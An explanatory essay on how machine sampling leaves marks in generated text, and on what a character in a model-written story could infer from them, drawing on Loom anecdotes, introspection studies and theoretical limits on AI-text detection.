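# Signs of machine-sampled text inside a transcript, and what a generated character could infer from them

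## What a generated character has to go on

A language model is a computer program that, given some text, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). To write with one, a computer picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text. People write stories this way, and characters in those stories sometimes remark that a machine is generating them. The remark is true, but the character may have no grounds for it, just as a novelist can have a character announce that he is in a book without anyone taking it as a discovery. Machine-sampled text (text produced this way) does carry marks of its origin, though, so a character's remark could in principle be based on evidence.

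### One token at a time

In the unfinished sentence "The postman put the letter in the", the seven words are the context, meaning all the text the model has when it predicts the next token. Suppose only four tokens could follow, and the model gives "box" 60%, "slot" 25%, "bag" 12% and "soup" 3%. (These numbers are invented, as are all the others about the postman. Real models assign probabilities to tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens.) The model outputs only the probabilities. A second, much simpler program called the decoder then samples, meaning it draws one token at random according to them, so "box" comes up six times in ten and "soup" about once in thirty-three.

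The randomness comes from the draw. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI systems behave differently from run to run, point out that the probabilities are the same every time if the model, context and numerical conditions are the same. So "soup" can be drawn even though the model had put 97% on something else. The word then joins the context, and the model continues a story in which a letter is in the soup. The ordinary loop doesn't go back and remove the word.

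Two kinds of setting change the odds before the draw. Temperature sharpens or flattens them: the decoder raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one, which leaves them alone at T = 1. Truncation removes the least likely tokens altogether. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Min-p keeps every token at least some fixed fraction as probable as the front-runner; with the fraction at a tenth, the bar for the postman's sentence is 6%, and "soup" goes. For the same sentence:

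| Setting (invented example) | box | slot | bag | soup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.5 | 82.2% | 14.3% | 3.3% | 0.2% |
| Temperature 1 | 60% | 25% | 12% | 3% |
| Temperature 2 | 43.2% | 27.9% | 19.3% | 9.7% |
| Temperature 1, top-k with k = 2 | 70.6% | 29.4% | 0 | 0 |
| Temperature 1, top-p with p = 0.95 | 61.9% | 25.8% | 12.4% | 0 |

Even a 3% token is worth worrying about because a passage takes so many draws. If unsuitable tokens together hold 1% of the probability at each step, a 300-token passage has a 95% chance of containing at least one. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced top-p sampling for this reason. In its experiments with GPT-2 Large, a small model by present standards, plain sampling drifted into incoherence because the long tail of improbable tokens, each negligible alone, came up too often in total. Always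 going for the most probable text produced loops instead.

Higher temperatures harm some newer models much more than others. La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, tested thirteen on a multiple-choice exam. When the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, six lost 17 to 38 points, mostly because the text ran on to the length limit or never reached an answer. The other seven lost at most 10. Default temperatures cluster between 0.6 and 1.0, below the point where most of this damage sets in. A transcript from a default setting will therefore tend to show fainter signs of sampling than one from a higher temperature, though the difference depends on the model.

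### The model and its characters

A base model is trained only to predict the next token across a huge body of text. A post-trained model is a base model trained further on dialogues to behave as a helpful assistant. A base model given the opening paragraph of a story continues the document. A post-trained model usually gets a request and replies as an assistant writing a story, so the people in the story are characters written by another character.

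Describing the assistant itself as a character comes from the simulator view. The blog Astral Codex Ten explains this view for lay readers and credits a September 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer Janus. On this view, a language model produces texts according to the rules and genres of language, much as physics produces events according to physical law. Darth Vader or a polite assistant can appear in such a text, but the model is no more identical with either than physics is with a falling rock. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) build on the same idea in *The Persona Selection Model*. They describe a base model continuing a story in which Linda has asked David to recommend her for a job he wants himself. To predict what David does next, the model needs some representation of what he wants. They propose that post-training mostly refines one such character, the Assistant, though they say they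 are unsure how complete this account is.

"Character" here means a speaker in the text whose lines the model predicts. The word implies nothing about experience.

The distinction matters when a character remarks on being generated. A character's line "a machine is writing us" is not good evidence that the model is confessing, because the same model, at the same moment, would also supply lines for a neighbour who calls him a lunatic. Astral Codex Ten argues that even a chatbot's statement that it is a machine learning model is only what training rewarded, and that training could as easily have rewarded it for claiming to be Darth Vader. If so, the fact that the statement is true is no evidence that anything in the model tracked the truth.

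The distinction also means that a character has more to go on than he could perceive in the story. A man locked in a cellar can't see the garden, but the model predicts his lines from the whole context, including the narrator's paragraph about the garden. He can even comment on an adjective repeated in the narration, which no one in a cellar could perceive. He can draw on every word so far, whatever the model picked up in training (including many stories about characters who find out they are fictional), and possibly the model's own probabilities.

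### What counts as noticing

A sign is any feature that appears more often in machine-sampled text than in human text, or less often. A character notices a sign when the sign's presence in the context makes the character's remark more likely.

Suppose the postman's letter lands in the soup, and the landlady looks into her bowl and says, "Who is writing this?" The model gave that line a probability of 1 in 1,000. If changing only "soup" to "box" lowers the probability to 1 in 100,000, then the remark depended on the soup, and she noticed it. But if the story had opened by explaining that the village is a computer simulation, and the line had a probability of 1 in 50 with either word, then the remark came from the premise, even if she says the word "soup". This comparison requires running the model, so someone who has only the transcript has to argue about what it would have shown.

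This standard is deliberately lower than the one used in research on whether models can report on their own workings. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) requires a report to be accurate, to depend causally on the internal state it describes, to come by an internal route, and to derive from a representation of that state. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) adopts the same four criteria and explains the second to mean that a change in the property would change the report. Noticing requires only the second criterion, applied to features of the text. The third, the internal route, would rule out the landlady altogether, because both papers exclude anything a model could infer from its own earlier output.

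The definition also doesn't settle whether anyone experiences anything. Comșa and Shanahan (2025) take a similar view in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* They count a self-report as introspective if it is accurate and a causal process connects it to the state it describes, and they say their one successful example presumably involves no conscious experience.

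However, a remark can depend on a sign without being about what the sign indicates. The landlady might say "Who is writing this?" at any sufficiently odd event, including one with an innocent explanation such as a drunk postman. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) found something similar in *Can LLMs Introspect?* when they re-examined a test in which models had to say whether researchers had tampered with their internal activity. They added trials in which nobody tampered and the prompt alone pushed the model towards some concept. Four open models often reported tampering there too, even when explicitly told to distinguish the two cases. The reports seem to have depended on something being unusual, not on tampering in particular. A character's remark that the world is machine-made may be no more specific than that. The test with "box" would not reveal this, so one would have to try other oddities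 as well.

### The words on the page and the model's predictions

The evidence for a remark could come from the words on the page or from how well those words match the model's own predictions. Any reader, human or machine, can see the loop, the contradiction and the letter in the soup. But "soup" looks the same in print whether the model gave it a probability of 3% or 0.003%, and only the model, or a person who has its probabilities, could tell which.

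The closest thing to a direct test of whether models rely on the text or on access to their own states concerns sampling temperature, a setting they cannot directly access. Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini Pro 1.0 to estimate its own temperature. At a low setting, it answered that its temperature was probably low because its recent responses had been consistent and not very creative, which is an inference from the text. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, objected to calling this introspection, and compared it to a patient who learns that he has a fever by reading the thermometer someone else used on him while he slept. They had four models write sentences about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game) at temperatures from 0 to 2 and then say whether the temperature was high or low. Whatever the real setting,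 models nearly always answered high after writing a "crazy" sentence and low after writing a factual one. In a second experiment, models judged their own temperature no better than another model's, and did no better than guessing on either. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) also concludes that the reports rested on surface cues that anyone could use, unlike a person's access to his own hunger, which others can only infer from outward signs.

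The second source contributed nothing measurable on that task, but it does carry information. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) gave post-trained models replies to the same twenty prompts, some from the model itself and some from other models. They measured entropy at each token, which is roughly how uncertain the model is about what comes next. In all five models they compared, entropy was lowest on the model's own text. The gap was near zero in the smallest models and grew with size. The base model they tested showed no such gap, but sampling temperature did affect base models' uncertainty, which shrank over the course of a passage at low temperatures and grew at high temperatures.

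This is also some evidence against the simulator view, at least for post-trained models. A pure simulator would have no reason to treat its own output differently from anyone else's, and Asvin G. and Lindsey read their results as a shift from simulating towards acting. But they mostly measured a change in probabilities, which is weaker evidence than a character saying that something is off. When they asked a model directly whether someone else had written the start of its answer, it could often tell, but through a separate mechanism from the one that lowered its uncertainty. They also tested short chat replies, not characters in long fiction.

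### Judging a remark

The marks that sampling leaves fall into five kinds.

- Repetition loops, in which a model repeats the same words and grows more likely to repeat them again.
- Contradictions and sudden jumps, such as a dead uncle who comes down to breakfast or a scene that changes city in the middle of a paragraph.
- Dates and objects out of their time, including a "present day" stuck near the model's knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contains little or nothing.
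- Habits of style and plot, the names, phrases and endings that turn up in story after story from the same model.
- Statistical regularities in how well the words fit a model's probabilities, which a reader can't measure by eye.

To judge whether a transcript supports a character's claim that he is being generated, a reader first needs to know how the passage was found, since the eeriest of a thousand sampled continuations is a different sort of evidence from a single sample. The reader can then weigh a sign by asking which explanations compete, how plausible each was beforehand, and how much better one of them predicts the text. The next step is to go through the five kinds of sign and ask how strong each one is as evidence in this transcript. A sign gave the character no support if the model could not detect it or if it made no difference to the remark. The last question is how much the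 signs justified, which depends heavily on the wording of the remark, since "Something is wrong with this village" needs far less support than "a language model is choosing my words".

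## Reported cases, and how the passages were selected

Most of the reported cases come from a small circle of people who wrote with GPT-3 and its successors between about 2021 and 2023. Many of them used a program called Loom, and how it works affects what their transcripts can show. *Multiversal views on language models* (Reynolds and McDonell, 2021) describes the idea behind Loom, that a story has many possible continuations at every point, so a writer can use the model to generate branching worlds and explore several. Reynolds and McDonell built and tested a GPT-3 writing interface on this principle.

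A finished story from Loom, which Janus developed, looks like a single run, but the writer builds it by asking for several continuations, picking one, and asking for several more from there. The writer can also go back to any earlier point and take another branch. In a public version, socketteer's *loom*, the writer can edit any passage, change the sampling settings along the way, and give the model a "hidden memory" that differs from one point in the tree to the next.

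People who have never heard of Loom do something similar. In AI Dungeon, a text adventure that a language model writes as the player types, the player can erase an output and rewind. *Choose-Your-Own-Adventure AI Dungeon Games* describes such a game as a tree whose branches the player sees one at a time. Anyone the player shows the story to doesn't see the erased branches.

### The cases

The neatest case comes from Astral Codex Ten's *Janus' GPT Wrangling*, in which GPT-3 writes a story set in the Victorian era and then has a character take out her cell phone. A human who put both in one text would probably be writing a dream sequence or science fiction, so as the model continues the story, the characters start to discuss the inconsistency and wonder whether they are in a dream or a simulation. Janus said that self-aware characters turned up most often after a mistake of this kind. But the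 post presents the story as an illustration of what tends to happen and includes no transcript, prompt or settings, so readers can't check whether the phone caused the characters' remarks.

In a second case from the same post, the generated text explicitly mentions a language model. Janus was using GPT-3 to draft documentation for Loom when the model got stuck, wrote "and" on six lines in a row, and continued, "This essay discusses how to use GPT-2, a large probability language model." Scott Alexander, who wrote the post, explains that GPT-3's training text included discussions of GPT-2, an earlier model known for getting stuck in loops, so a loop made GPT-3 more likely to bring up GPT-2. If he is right, the line did depend on a real sign, though it named the wrong model. However, the document was already about writing with an AI, so GPT-3 was fairly likely to mention a language model even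 without the loop. The line also reads like the opening of a new essay, with no character who could have noticed the loop.

The most elaborate case imitates a chapter of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a fan novel. Professor Quirrell teaches Harry about magical books that hold every possible branch of a story, a slide begins to type itself, and Harry suggests that a universe is coming into being as he reads. Alexander asks how the story became this self-aware and answers "via rigged demo". Janus had spent a long time choosing among branches and picked a favourite, and Alexander quoted its best parts. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten still objected that the question assumed what it was supposed to explain, because the passage was a pruned branch.

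Janus later described the GPT-4 base model, which OpenAI had opened only to selected researchers. Janus was still waiting for permission to share its outputs, so other people had only the description. In their first substantial session, they started from a piece of their own writing and read four continuations of 100 tokens at a time. They saw indirect allusions to self-awareness but nothing "extremely overt", such as the model addressing them. They thought some branches would probably have led to overt self-awareness quickly, and that they had probably steered away from those branches to keep the piece on its planned course.

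In other sessions with the same model, after the text had become partly incoherent, the model several times produced a scolding for letting it generate such gibberish and then ended the document. Janus says earlier base models were more tolerant of flaws. The scoldings are better evidence of noticing than the Harry Potter story, because they were about a real fault and happened repeatedly. The number of incoherent passages that drew no complaint is not reported.

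The fullest notes come from the 2023 AI Safety Camp, where small teams try out research projects. *Situational awareness example* (Chakrabarti, 2023) describes sessions with GPT-4 and with code-davinci-002, the base model behind GPT-3.5. In a wide variety of conversations with base models, characters remarked on weirdness that had built up in the context and might blurt out something like "are we in a simulation?" They seldom took the thought further. Chakrabarti suggests that base models may jump around too much to do so, particularly at high temperatures.

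Two of the prompts show how much the opening can matter. In one, two robot inventors from Stanisław Lem's stories announce in the first line that they are simulated. They plan the simulation's destruction in two of the four printed continuations, but this isn't evidence that they noticed it, because the prompt had already stated it. In the other prompt, two characters from Vernor Vinge's fiction gossip about a lawsuit that the beings of the future have brought against the AI designers of the 2020s. In one branch, the characters conclude that they are in a simulation, and mostly argue about whether it is true. This is more interesting because the prompt doesn't mention a simulation, though it does mention AI and the end of all life.

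Chakrabarti calls the observations "weak hunches" and declines to call the sessions experiments. Chakrabarti also offers the ordinary explanation that the training data is full of simulation stories, from *The Matrix* to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that we may be living in a simulation. The Victorian phone anecdote in the notes comes from Astral Codex Ten, so its appearance in both places is not independent evidence.

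### Does generated text drift?

Janus (2023) argues in *How LLMs are and are not myopic* that "larger models often become aware that they are a LLM generating text". The reason given is that generated text drifts away from the kind of text the model was trained on, and the model can detect the difference. If so, the phone and the loop are special cases of a general pattern, and any sufficiently long machine-sampled passage would give its characters something to notice, whether or not it contained a blunder.

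Janus presented this as personal experience. GPT-4 wrote most of the post's wording, with Janus prompting it and choosing among branches in Loom, but Janus endorsed the result as accurate. Matt Goldenberg replied that he was quite sceptical and wanted to see examples. He would be very surprised if models spontaneously said they were language models unless someone had told them so or steered them that way. Sheikh Abdur Raheem Ali vouched for the effect in a larger model whose outputs he was not allowed to share. He had first come across it by accident while choosing among branches, and expected it to still appear in an experiment that picked continuations at random. Goldenberg said such an experiment would be enough evidence for him.

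The two sides agreed on the test. Janus replied that many users of base models had noticed the phenomenon and that a group they were mentoring was working on measuring it. Someone later asked for an update in the fuller thread under *How LLMs are and are not myopic* and got no reply. Nobody appears to have published a controlled count of how often base models make such remarks unprompted.

The person who asked for the update also objected in principle that training penalises a model for claiming to be a language model, unless such claims occur in the training text. That is true, and it limits how often a model should say such things when it continues ordinary human writing. But the training text is fixed in advance, and training doesn't score a base model on how it continues its own mistakes, so the penalty doesn't directly determine what the model does after making one. The "and" loop also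 suggests that the training text contained discussion of language models alongside some of the faults they produce.

Another commenter asked whether the effect occurs at temperature 1 with no top-k or other truncation. Generated text can drift from the training text because the decoder sharpens, flattens or truncates the model's probabilities, or because the model's predictions are wrong. Sampling at temperature 1 without truncation removes the first cause. If the model also predicted its training text perfectly, its stories would have the same statistics as the stories it learned from, and its characters would remark on being generated as often as characters in those stories do.

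Real models aren't perfect, so some drift is possible even at temperature 1. A model can also be better at recognising a bad sentence than at avoiding one. For example, it may settle on a murderer in chapter one, and by chapter five none of the clues fit. It can then detect the mistake from the text in its context, as any reader could.

The nearest later experiment gives the general claim little support. When Asvin G. and Lindsey had the base version of Llama-3.1-70B write twenty continuations of web text at temperature 1, the model's uncertainty stayed roughly flat over the passage. One might have expected it to climb if long samples looked steadily stranger to the model that wrote them. But this was an average over web text, so a rare remark in a story, after a rare blunder, would hardly affect it.

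### How many continuations did someone read?

A single striking passage is hard to interpret unless someone has measured how often such passages occur. Suppose that 0.5% of continuations contain a remark about being generated. (This figure, like all those in the rest of this section, is invented.) A user who reads one continuation will almost certainly see no such remark, but a user who reads 200 has a 63% chance of seeing at least one, because the chance of seeing none is 0.995^200, or 37%. The table gives the same calculation for other rates.

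| Share of continuations with a remark (invented) | Chance of at least one in 20 | In 200 | In 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.5% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 64% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The 63% and 64% entries run along a diagonal. When a user posts one eerie passage, readers can't tell from it whether such passages turn up in one in twenty samples or one in two thousand.

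Honest reports of a first attempt have the same problem. If a thousand people each sample one continuation at the 0.5% rate, about five will see a remark, and those five are the most likely to post about it. To interpret a report, a reader therefore needs to know how many continuations were read in total by everyone whose result would have reached the reader if it had been strange enough, and usually nobody knows that number.

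Branching tools add a stronger kind of selection, because the user chooses repeatedly within one story. Suppose a user reads four continuations at each of ten points and always keeps the strangest. The user has read only 40 continuations, but someone choosing at random at the same points would make the same ten choices about once in a million attempts (4^10 = 1,048,576).

The user's choices also change what the model writes next. Each strange passage the user keeps becomes part of the context, and strange contexts make strange remarks more likely, even if the user never picked a continuation because it contained one. Janus observed that text written in Loom tends to end up describing itself and Loom, although users introduce those ideas only by choosing branches. Janus added that they often favour things, such as interesting and consistent text, that are likely to lead there.

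The character may still have had grounds for her reaction. A lady who has been handed a phone, a steam-powered television and a second phone may be reacting to all three. But a human who likes anachronisms collected them for her, so their number reflects that person's choices more than how often the model makes such mistakes.

### What a usable record contains

Someone who wants to judge a transcript needs five things that the finished text doesn't show.

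- The model, by exact name and version, and whether it is a base model or a post-trained one. "GPT-3" is too vague, since OpenAI released several versions under that name and they behaved differently.
- The settings: temperature, truncation and the length of each continuation. A change partway through the story also belongs here.
- The whole prompt, with any system instructions or hidden memory. If the opening of the Lem story were lost, the robots' talk of a simulation would look spontaneous.
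- The number of continuations the user read, at each branching point and in total, and the rule for choosing among them. "I took the first one every time" is a perfectly good rule. Astral Codex Ten links to the prompt and full text of the Harry Potter story but doesn't say how many branches Janus rejected.
- Every edit, including small ones. A human who corrects a wrong date has removed a sign, and a human who inserts a leading sentence may have planted one.

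The introduction to *language ex machina*, an essay generated by code-davinci-002, is a partial record of how the text was made. It names the model, gives the opening prompt (a heading and a single punctuation mark), and discloses curation in Loom and occasional small edits. Most transcripts come with less, but "curation" could mean that the human rejected ten branches or ten thousand. A saved Loom tree would show how many, unless the user had deleted some.

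A reader who has the model, the settings and the full text before the remark can sample again instead of guessing at the selection. For the Victorian story, the reader would take the text up to the sentence after the phone appears and generate 200 continuations, then change the phone to a fan and generate 200 more. The reader would have to keep all of them, because choosing among them would spoil the comparison. If 12 of the first set contain a remark about a dream or a simulation and only one of the second does, the phone made the difference, since luck alone would produce a gap that wide less than one time in a hundred. Any branches the original user threw away before the phone appeared don't affect the comparison, because both sets start from the same story.

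## How to weigh a sign: hypotheses, prior odds and likelihood ratios

If taking the phone out of the Victorian story and resampling stops its characters from talking about dreams and simulations, then they had noticed the phone. That doesn't settle whether the phone gave them good reason to suspect a machine, because human writers also put phones in Victorian stories.

### Rival explanations

A human author may have included the phone by mistake. A human may have included it on purpose, because the story is about a dream, a time traveller or a simulation. A human may be quoting or imitating a machine, for instance in a parody of AI fiction. Or a language model may have generated the text. Some of these explanations are much more likely than others before we see the phone, and some make a phone much more likely. The table shows the calculation for 100,000 Victorian stories.

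| Source of the story (all numbers invented) | Stories | Chance of a phone | Stories with a phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, ordinary story | 90,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 9 |
| Human, dream, time-travel or simulation plot | 900 | 1 in 10 | 90 |
| Human, quoting or imitating a machine | 100 | 1 in 10 | 10 |
| Machine-sampled | 9,000 | 1 in 100 | 90 |

Machines produced 9% of all the stories and 45% of the 199 that contain a phone. A reader who compared machine stories only with ordinary human stories would count 90 against 9 and be 91% sure that a story with a phone came from a machine. The other 100 stories with a phone are dream stories, which are easy to forget because there are so few of them overall, but which often contain phones.

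Other details can help distinguish a dream plot from a blunder. An author who plans a dream usually gives the phone a role in the story, whereas a phone in sampled text may appear without explanation and be gone by the next paragraph. Imitation is harder to rule out because someone who imitates machine text well includes the same signs on purpose. Only outside information, such as a saved Loom tree, can settle the question.

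### Odds and bits

Bayes' rule turns this counting into a formula. For any two hypotheses,

odds after seeing the sign = odds before × likelihood ratio

where the likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the sign is under one hypothesis than under the other. In the table, a phone is 100 times more probable in a machine-sampled story than in an ordinary human one, so odds of 1 to 10 on the machine become 10 to 1. Against the dream plot, the machine starts ahead at 10 to 1, but the likelihood ratio is 1/10 and the odds end up even. The phone is evidence for the machine against one rival and evidence against it when compared with the other, so a likelihood ratio means nothing until one knows what the rival is.

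Ratios are easier to handle as bits, their base-2 logarithms, because bits can be added instead of multiplied. One bit doubles the odds, and 10 bits multiply them by 1,024. The phone counts for 6.6 bits when the alternative is the ordinary story and −3.3 bits when the alternative is the dream plot.

Suppose the odds that a machine wrote the story start at 1 to 1,000, and each word adds 0.02 bits of evidence on average (both numbers are invented). Reaching even odds takes about 10 bits, or 500 words, and reaching 1,000 to 1 in favour takes about 20 bits, or 1,000 words. At that rate, the phone's 6.6 bits equal about 330 words of ordinary text. But the total is correct only if each new piece of evidence counts for what it adds to the earlier ones. A second phone in the same Victorian story is not very surprising under any hypothesis, so it adds much less than 6.6 bits.

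### Why evidence grows with length

The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, so the bits of evidence in a passage are the sum of the bits at each token. If the text comes from the machine, the average per token is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two sources. At one position, this is the average of the bits that each possible token would supply, weighted by how often the machine produces that token.

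Suppose human writers finish the postman's sentence with the invented probabilities that the model gave at temperature 1, and the machine samples at temperature 0.5. Then "box" is 0.45 bits of evidence for the machine, which picks it 82.2% of the time against 60% for people, and "soup" is 3.9 bits of evidence for a human. If the machine is writing, a token like this one gives an average of 0.19 bits in its favour, so 53 of them would give about 10 bits. If the landlady knew that the temperature was 0.5, she should take the letter in the soup as a sign of a human author, even though it looks like a typical machine blunder.

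At most positions in real text, the two sources differ by much less than this, and the amount of evidence varies a lot around its average. If the evidence comes in many small, roughly independent pieces, a passage that supplies 10 bits on average will supply fewer than 5 about one time in six. If the two sources are identical, the average is zero and no amount of text can distinguish them.

### The limit on any detector

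Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, derived a limit that applies to any method of telling the two sources apart. They measured success by AUROC, which is the chance that a detector gives a random machine passage a higher score than a random human one. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. The limit is

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources give to any one set of passages. It is 0 if the sources are identical and 1 if they never produce the same passage.

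By that definition, the share of machine text that any detector flags can exceed the share of human text it flags by at most TV. Averaging the best possible detection rate over every false-alarm rate from 0 to 100% gives the formula. The highest possible AUROC is about 0.6 when TV is 0.1 and 0.68 when TV is 0.2. To flag 90% of machine text but only 1% of human text, a detector needs a TV of at least 0.89.

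Sadasivan and colleagues expected TV to fall as models improve. As evidence, they estimated the TV between human web text and the output of each of the four sizes of GPT-2, and found that it was lower for larger models at every passage length they tried. The estimate was crude because they sorted the whole vocabulary into five groups and compared sequences of groups. It also covers only GPT-2, which dates from 2019.

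Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that TV depends on how much text the detector sees. As the number of independent passages from the same source grows, TV approaches 1 exponentially fast, so any fixed difference between the sources eventually becomes detectable. The number of passages needed grows roughly as 1/TV², where TV is the distance for a single passage, so halving that distance quadruples the number needed. Detection takes more passages when they depend on one another, as sentences on the same topic do.

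In one experiment with GPT-2 text, a simple classifier's AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.97 when it judged two passages together. The best possible detector's estimated AUROC rose from 0.58 for single words to 0.97 for six-word sequences. Part of that second rise may be an artefact, because few six-word sequences occur twice in a sample of this size, so two sets of human passages would look different too.

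The two papers don't contradict each other, because the formula holds for text of any length if we use the TV for that length. The strength of a character's evidence therefore depends on when she speaks. A woman who announces on the first page that a machine is writing her has very little evidence unless that page contains a blunder. After 50,000 words, she could base the same claim on thousands of faint signs.

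Chakraborty and colleagues show that the best possible detector simply compares the probabilities of the text under the two sources. *Machine Text Detectors are Membership Inference Attacks* (Koike, Dugan and colleagues, 2026) proves the same thing and gives the detector's error rate. If human and machine text are equally common, it is wrong with probability (1 − TV)/2, where TV is the total variation distance between the two sources. When TV is 0.2, it is wrong 40% of the time. Nobody knows the true probabilities of human text, so real detectors have to approximate them.

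### Why better models leave fewer signs

There is also a theoretical reason to expect signs to weaken. *Why GANs are overkill for NLP* (Alvarez-Melis, Garg and Kalai, 2022) shows that any method of telling a model's samples from human text can be used to improve the model. Suppose a reader scores passages from 0 to 1 for how machine-made they look, and the model's samples score higher than human text by a on average. Multiplying the probability of every passage by e^(−a × score), then rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one, gives a second model that produces high-scoring passages less often. It also predicts human text better, lowering the average surprise (the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the text) by at least a²/2 per passage. For a = 0.2, the reduction is at least 0.02 nats, or about 0.03 bits.

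So if a model already predicts human text as well as any model of its kind can, no such reader exists. This argument works only if a model of that kind could absorb what the reader knows. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues give an example of a model that can't. Suppose a program can guess people's ages only by drawing evenly from 0 up to some maximum. The maximum that best predicts the world's population is 119, the age of the oldest person alive at the time, because any lower maximum would rule out that person's age. But then about 17% of the ages the program generates are over 100, so anyone could tell them from real ones.

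Deng, Bakhtin and colleagues (2020) tried this kind of improvement on real models in *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text Generation*. They gave a language model 120 tokens of a news article, had it generate the next 40, and trained a classifier to tell its continuations from the real ones. *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text* (2020), a companion paper, reports that this was not difficult for the models of the time. Deng and colleagues then used the classifier's scores to adjust the model's probabilities. Perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between at each step, fell from 17.57 to about 14.6 on articles the model had not seen.

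The adjusted model predicted human news better than the original model did, by 0.26 bits per token. The original model's probabilities must therefore have differed from those of human text by at least that much, or about 10 bits over 40 tokens. When Deng and colleagues started from a better model with the same number of parameters and a perplexity of 14.89, a classifier of the same size gained only 0.19 bits per token. This is consistent with better predictors leaving less for a reader to find, though it is only one comparison between two small models.

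Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, proved that ordinary training, without any classifier, can produce a model whose continuations a limited reader can't tell from real ones. Their theorem concerns recurrent neural networks, an older design than the one behind today's chatbots, and readers up to a fixed size that look at a window of k tokens. If such a reader could tell the difference, a slightly larger network could build the reader in and predict better. So if a slightly larger network, fully trained, predicts hardly any better, we can conclude without searching that no such reader exists.

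When a character examines a transcript, the model itself is doing the reading, and it is about as powerful as the model that wrote the story. Its unmodified samples should therefore look human to it even if its predictions are imperfect, as long as they are about as good as a model of its size can make. This conflicts with Janus's claim that larger models often become aware that they are generating text, unless real transcripts depart from the argument's conditions, as most do.

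### Where the argument breaks

The most common departure comes from the decoder. In *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts*, Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida (2025) had a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, write counterparts to 2,000 human texts from 11 domains under 37 sampling settings. They measured variety partly by the average number of words before the share of distinct words drops below 72%.

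| Source | Words before variety drops |
|---|---|
| Human | 95 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 28 |
| Temperature 0.7 | 39 |
| Temperature 1 | 121 |
| Temperature 1.3 | 15,265 |
| Top-p 0.5 | 29 |
| Top-p 0.95 | 84 |

Low temperatures and heavy truncation make the text much more repetitive than human writing, and high temperatures produce nonsense that hardly ever repeats a word. Temperature 1 comes fairly close to the human figure, as the argument predicts, but overshoots it.

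The sign therefore points in opposite directions at different settings. Many detectors assume that human text is more surprising than machine text, and Dubois and colleagues saw AUROC scores go from 0.99 to 0.01 when only the settings changed. A score of 0.01 means the detector ranked almost every pair of human and machine texts the wrong way round. *Unveiling Spectral Mechanisms in Training-Free LLM Text Detection* (2026) reports a similar reversal above a temperature of 1.2. *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled* (2019) found that detectors trained on one sampling method generally did poorly on others. "A machine sampled this" covers many hypotheses, one for each model and setting, so a sign's likelihood ratio has to be averaged over them unless the reader knows which one applies.

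Post-training also breaks the argument, because it deliberately moves a model away from predicting human text. In *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) gave the first sentences of 256 human passages to the base and post-trained versions of Llama-3-8B and submitted the continuations to two commercial detectors. The detectors gave the base model's text a 97% and 99% probability of having a human author, and the post-trained model's text 30% and 17%. Xu and colleagues conclude that current detectors mostly pick up the effects of post-training, so a detector looking for something else might still find signs in the base model's text. Even so, a chatbot transcript probably carries more evidence of being machine-sampled than a base model transcript of the same length.

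Unusual prompts are a further problem. Training lowers a model's average surprise on its training text, so the model gets little training on contexts that are rare there. Cao and Vempala's guarantee covers the next k tokens after an opening that comes from the same source as the training text. A prompt in which two of Lem's robots plot the end of their simulation may not meet that condition. Ten pages of the model's own earlier output may not meet it either, and such output makes up most of the context in a long machine-sampled story.

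Finally, real training falls short of the ideal because data and computing power are limited. Learning one token at a time would still work in principle, since the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and a model that gave every token the right probability would give the whole text the right probability. But some tokens are very hard to get right in order. Cao and Vempala give the example of a text that begins "The prime factors of 49990139543 are". A human can write such sentences easily by choosing the primes first and multiplying them. A model working from left to right is given the product first and has to factor it. With large enough numbers it will fail, though any reader with a calculator can check the answer.

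Detective stories pose the same problem, because a novelist can choose the murderer before planting the clues. Cao and Vempala's theorem avoids this problem only by allowing the model a running time that grows at least exponentially with the length of the window, so it guarantees little about a whole chapter. Deng and colleagues found the same problem on a small scale. Their best results came from a classifier that read the whole passage in both directions. A classifier that read only from left to right, as the language model does, gave about the same gain as training a model twice the size.

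### Where the prior comes from

If a hypothesis starts with a probability of zero, no evidence can raise it, because zero times any likelihood ratio is still zero. The relevant prior here is that of the model that predicts the character's lines. Someone reading the transcript usually knows that a machine wrote it, but the model can use only its training and the context.

A model whose training text never mentioned computer-generated text could hardly write a character who concludes that she is made of it. Models like this now exist, or nearly do. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) describes Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1930. Its developers used older software to convert scanned pages to text, because newer AI tools can insert modern facts into old documents. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) lists other models whose training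 text ends in 1875, 1899, 1900 and 1913.

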